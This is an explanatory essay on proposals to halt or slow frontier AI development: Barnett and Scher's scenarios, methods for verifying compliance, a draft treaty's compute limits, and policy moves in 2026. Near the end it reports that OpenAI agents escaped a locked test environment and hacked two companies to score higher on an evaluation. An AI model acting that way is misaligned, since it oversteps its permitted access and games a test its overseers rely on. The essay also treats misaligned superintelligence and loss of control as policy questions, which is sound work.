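In the US National Project, the US government takes over AI companies, partners with them or builds a project of its own. It keeps chips and models away from rivals and races to build superintelligence, probably by using AI to do the research. If the United States wins, it gains a lead too large for any other country to challenge and uses it to shut down competing projects. Misuse is less likely because fewer people have access to the models. But the race leaves little time for alignment, Russia or China might threaten war to prevent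 an American victory, and whoever controls the project could seize power. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, any of which would make the plan fail, including a superintelligence that cannot overcome nuclear deterrence and so does not give the United States the lead it sought.

Under Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China each threaten to disrupt the other's AI development, without a central project or a treaty. They would start with cyberattacks or corrupted training data and ultimately destroy data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues had described a version of this as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threats keep AI weak only if each country can detect a dangerous project in the other and stop it before it is finished. AI projects must therefore be secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to a rival government. Each attack may also teach the victim how to block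 the next one, until sabotage no longer works. The risk of war is rated high because attacks could escalate. Even if the two countries came to trust each other, they might still rush to build misaligned AI for economic reasons.

In Off Switch and Halt, governments first build the kind of off switch that Bourgon had proposed, with worldwide reach. They can build it without agreeing on how large the risk is or when to use it. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might hold the authority to use it. Governments could call a Halt in response to an emergency, such as an AI escaping from its developers, or before anything goes wrong. They would first impose a pause of months or years, perhaps only in the United States if its lead were large enough. A global moratorium would follow, possibly for decades, until people had good reason to trust that development could resume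 safely. Narrow AI systems for biology and medicine could continue. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues later drafted an agreement for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Barnett and Scher find only the international halt acceptable because it is the only scenario designed to give alignment research as long as it needs. They argue that winning a race doesn't help, since a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whichever country built it. They rate lock-in as a medium risk because central control over computing could serve an authoritarian government. They hope a treaty with the same rules for every country would make this less likely than a halt imposed by one country on the rest.

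The ratings favor the Halt over its rivals. Barnett and Scher seem to rate a Halt that works and list the difficulty of achieving one separately as a drawback, whereas their ratings for the National Project already include its chances of going wrong. A Halt that one country secretly broke could be quite dangerous. They partly answer this by arguing that much of the Off Switch would be useful anyway. For instance, better security and the ability to find dangerous projects would also help against terrorists. The table also gives war and extinction equal space, although humanity could recover from most wars. A reader who cares mainly about loss of control would rank Threat of Sabotage second, well ahead of the National Project.

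### Premises a critic would reject

In an appendix, Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their plans if badly wrong. The first is that a Halt is feasible, which requires enough countries to agree to it and be able to enforce it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, and American labs and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone. A global Halt would bind China as well, so that fear is mostly an objection to a pause that begins in the United States. But Axios also reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap. A Halt becomes harder to enforce as such models improve, since nobody can recall them.

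Even people who favor restraint have doubts about this premise. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably restrain AI development a great deal, even though this would delay AI's benefits. The essay argues that the hard questions are practical, especially between countries, and is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation.

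More of the argument depends on the premise that alignment is hard. If ordinary engineering can align a superintelligence, a Halt postpones enormous benefits for little gain in safety. It would also matter a great deal who built one first, and the case for the National Project would look much stronger. Barnett and Scher do not argue for this premise at length and refer readers to earlier work, including Barnett and Gillen's report. The doubts about how training selects among goals therefore also apply to the agenda.

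A critic could also dispute how quickly they expect AI to go from human-level to superhuman. If that took many decades, developers would have far longer to find and fix problems. Someone more optimistic about defenses against biological weapons would see less danger in the Light-Touch response, although better vaccines would not help align a superintelligence.

### Slowing down without stopping

Supporters of the most serious alternative to a Halt accept much of this but would let AI development continue. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay calling for a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep scaling toward superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, giving governments more time to deal with job losses, concentrated power and the danger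 of losing control. Researchers could also study each more capable generation of models before building the next, an advantage that a Halt gives up.

Barnett and Scher had considered a similar idea in May 2025, a deal under which the United States and China slowly build stronger AI while monitoring each other. They objected that no agreement can yet ban misaligned AI while allowing broad progress, because current methods cannot reliably tell misaligned AI apart from other advances. A slow approach would therefore still depend on alignment being tractable.

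This is a strong objection if the signatories plan to use tests to decide when the next step is safe, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave. It is a weaker objection to slowing down in itself, because a decade would give developers more time to notice and solve problems, which Barnett and Scher say a race denies them. They acknowledge that such a deal would need much of the same monitoring as a Halt, and their main complaint is that these proposals put too little emphasis on being able to stop. If the slowdown came with that ability, the remaining disagreement would be over whether scaling should continue until someone finds a danger or wait until someone can show that the next step is safe.

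## How an international halt would work and be checked, 2024–2026

Since 2024, Barnett and his co-authors have studied how rival governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement to slow or stop AI development. Their plans rely mostly on counting AI chips and monitoring how people use them.

### Why the plans act on chips

Developers make AI more capable by using more compute and finding better algorithms. Algorithms are ideas, which spread through papers and conversation, and trained models are files that anyone with access can copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that the weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted.

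Advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce these processors.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the heat, substations and transmission lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of under 100 might be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so some chips would be unaccounted for from the start.

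Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few. Authorities therefore have a much better chance of preventing the training of a dangerous model than of controlling one that already exists.

### Ten ways to detect cheating

Barnett co-wrote *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) with Wasil, Reed and one other colleague. The paper examines ten methods for detecting secret data centers and forbidden training runs. Governments can use five of them without the suspect's permission, three require access to the suspect's facilities, and two require special chips.

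| Method | Requires | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial sensing | No permission | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
| Whistleblowers | No permission | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | No permission | Put the data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | No permission | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | No permission | Buy through shell companies |
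| Data center inspections | Access | Hide chips or falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Access | Hide production lines |
| AI developer inspections | Access | Hide code or move the work to an unregistered organization |
| Chip location tracking | Special chips | Alter the chip or fake its location |
| Chips that report forbidden use | Special chips | Alter the chip's built-in software or spread the training out |

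The methods partly make up for one another's gaps. A satellite may miss a data center under a mountain, but the site still uses electricity, and someone had to buy or make its chips. But a government that made its own chips and installed them at a military power plant might get past customs data, energy monitoring and inspectors all at once. Wasil and colleagues recommend that future researchers test verification plans against schemes like this.

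Chips with special features could make the other methods far more effective, but the chips already in use lack them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also found that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspections could often take their place. In the near term, then, verification depends largely on how much access rivals will grant each other. The New START treaty offers some precedent, as it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces.

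### What exists and what is missing

A Halt may need to restrict the initial training of new models, post-training, which modifies an existing model, and inference, which means running one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of 35 measures that could help. They rated 15 as high, meaning no technical hurdle remains, and 12 as medium, meaning they need significant work. The other 8 lack even a working prototype.

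Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centers, cap the compute used in training and limit the release of open models. They could also shut down chip factories in a way that rivals can confirm. It would take more work to gather chips into declared data centers, protect model weights from theft and define which research to ban. Nobody yet has chips with secure location reporting or dependable built-in controls, or models that resist retraining for dangerous purposes. Most of the five plans that Barnett and colleagues compared rely on at least one of these missing technologies.

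The grades cover technology only. Espionage and tracking researchers' movements both rate high, although many countries would object to them.

One plan avoids much of the difficulty by stopping the production of new AI chips. Rivals can easily check whether advanced chip factories are running, and Barnett and colleagues thought that stopping production early enough might delay dangerous AI by decades. But they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years, so the plan becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

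### The limits in the draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta published a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, on which each has a veto. A technical body would run it from day to day. The limits on training are in FLOP:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
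| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of post-training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limits low to allow for better algorithms, and they call the numbers their best guesses.

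Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

The largest cluster allowed outside monitoring would need about two years to reach the training ban. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve half their top speed:

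16 chips × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Both would take twice as long with 16-bit numbers. A data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, which is why the draft puts inspectors on site.

The same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for modifying older models, in 73 days, so someone could break that rule without ever owning enough chips to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to drop to 8 H100s, but that would only double the time needed.

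The draft also sets inconsistent deadlines for countries to find their chips. Article V gives them 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. Two years seems more realistic, because the authors expect small clusters to be hard to find.

### Research, inspections and force

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training over many sites, or improve AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited category. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers,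 of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. They admit that a few people using ordinary computers to develop a different kind of AI could escape notice.

A country that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling for one, and each country can face up to 20 a year. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so as written, each could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, but the veto power is a serious flaw in an agreement between rivals that don't trust each other.

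Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centers. Members agree not to retaliate against one another for such actions, but that agreement doesn't bind countries outside the treaty. The draft cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as precedent. It also cites North Korea, which left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and continued its program despite sanctions.

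Appendix C describes a gradual route to all this in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
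4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on alignment and on social dangers such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path and give no dates. AI would keep improving through the first three stages, so a slow start could make the final agreement's goals much harder to achieve.

### The costs its authors accept

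Scher and colleagues concede that a Halt would give up some of AI's benefits, but argue that people could keep using existing models and that narrow applications could keep improving. Neither would replace whatever a more capable general model might have done for medicine or science.

They also accept that tracking researchers would add to the risk of authoritarian control. They consider the current path worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Shared international control and narrow legal powers would reduce the danger of abuse. This reply is strongest if superintelligence is close, because if it is far off, people would be surveilled now to prevent a more speculative tyranny.

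Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets. The draft would bar inspectors from taking data away from training sites and let sensitive facilities rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might see this special treatment as unfair.

Under a halt, the United States would lose its lead in AI and investors would lose money. The authors reply only in general terms that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They put the American lead in 2025 at about six months, so losing it would be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. They don't estimate the market losses, so a government that thought the risk was far below 10% would have little to help it weigh those losses against the risk.

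### Better algorithms and scattered training

A compute limit works only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a 16-chip cluster could train a model in two years, a year of progress would cut the time it needs to train an equally capable model to eight months at the low estimate, or 12 days at the high estimate.

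Barnett largely grants this objection. He thinks governments would need to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A long Halt would therefore depend on research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify because countries may refuse to open classified research programs to foreign inspectors. He sees some hope in how few people can advance the frontier, because others might notice if they disappeared into a secret project. This safeguard would matter much less once AI systems could do the research.

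Developers could also spread training over many small sites. With 25 clusters of 16 H100s, or 400 chips in total, they could reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit in a month if spreading the work didn't slow it down. This would be illegal because the draft counts clusters that work together as one, but someone would have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, although a skilled adversary might disguise those. A training run a hundred times larger would need 2,500 such sites to finish in a month and would be far harder to conceal. Scattered training is therefore a bigger threat if better algorithms have already made small runs dangerous.

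Neither a compute limit nor a research ban would help much against a dangerous model that already exists. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest open models, so people could run such a model without monitoring. The draft lets existing models run on the grounds that, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. That judgment already looks dated. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

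Barnett argues that nobody can tell in advance when restraint will become impossible, so governments should prepare early. He wants them to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in few places, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. He says these steps fall short of a halt and would be a relatively small burden. But if nobody can recognize the point of no return, it may already have passed, so the case for preparing depends on that burden being small.

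### How far policy had moved by late 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Such a pause resembles a Halt, but Anthropic wanted it to be temporary, while a Halt could last for decades.

On July 28, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Willison (2026). Axios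 reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter's request is close to an Off Switch. Unlike a Halt, it would not stop anything now or limit training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six American companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Those steps may reveal more about how companies manage their models, but they don't cap training, count chips or bind other countries.

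Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so development would continue unless the government found a reason to stop a particular project, whereas a Halt would ban large training runs from the outset.

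The power to block training would give the United States part of an Off Switch at home, but it would not stop a Chinese company from continuing to train.
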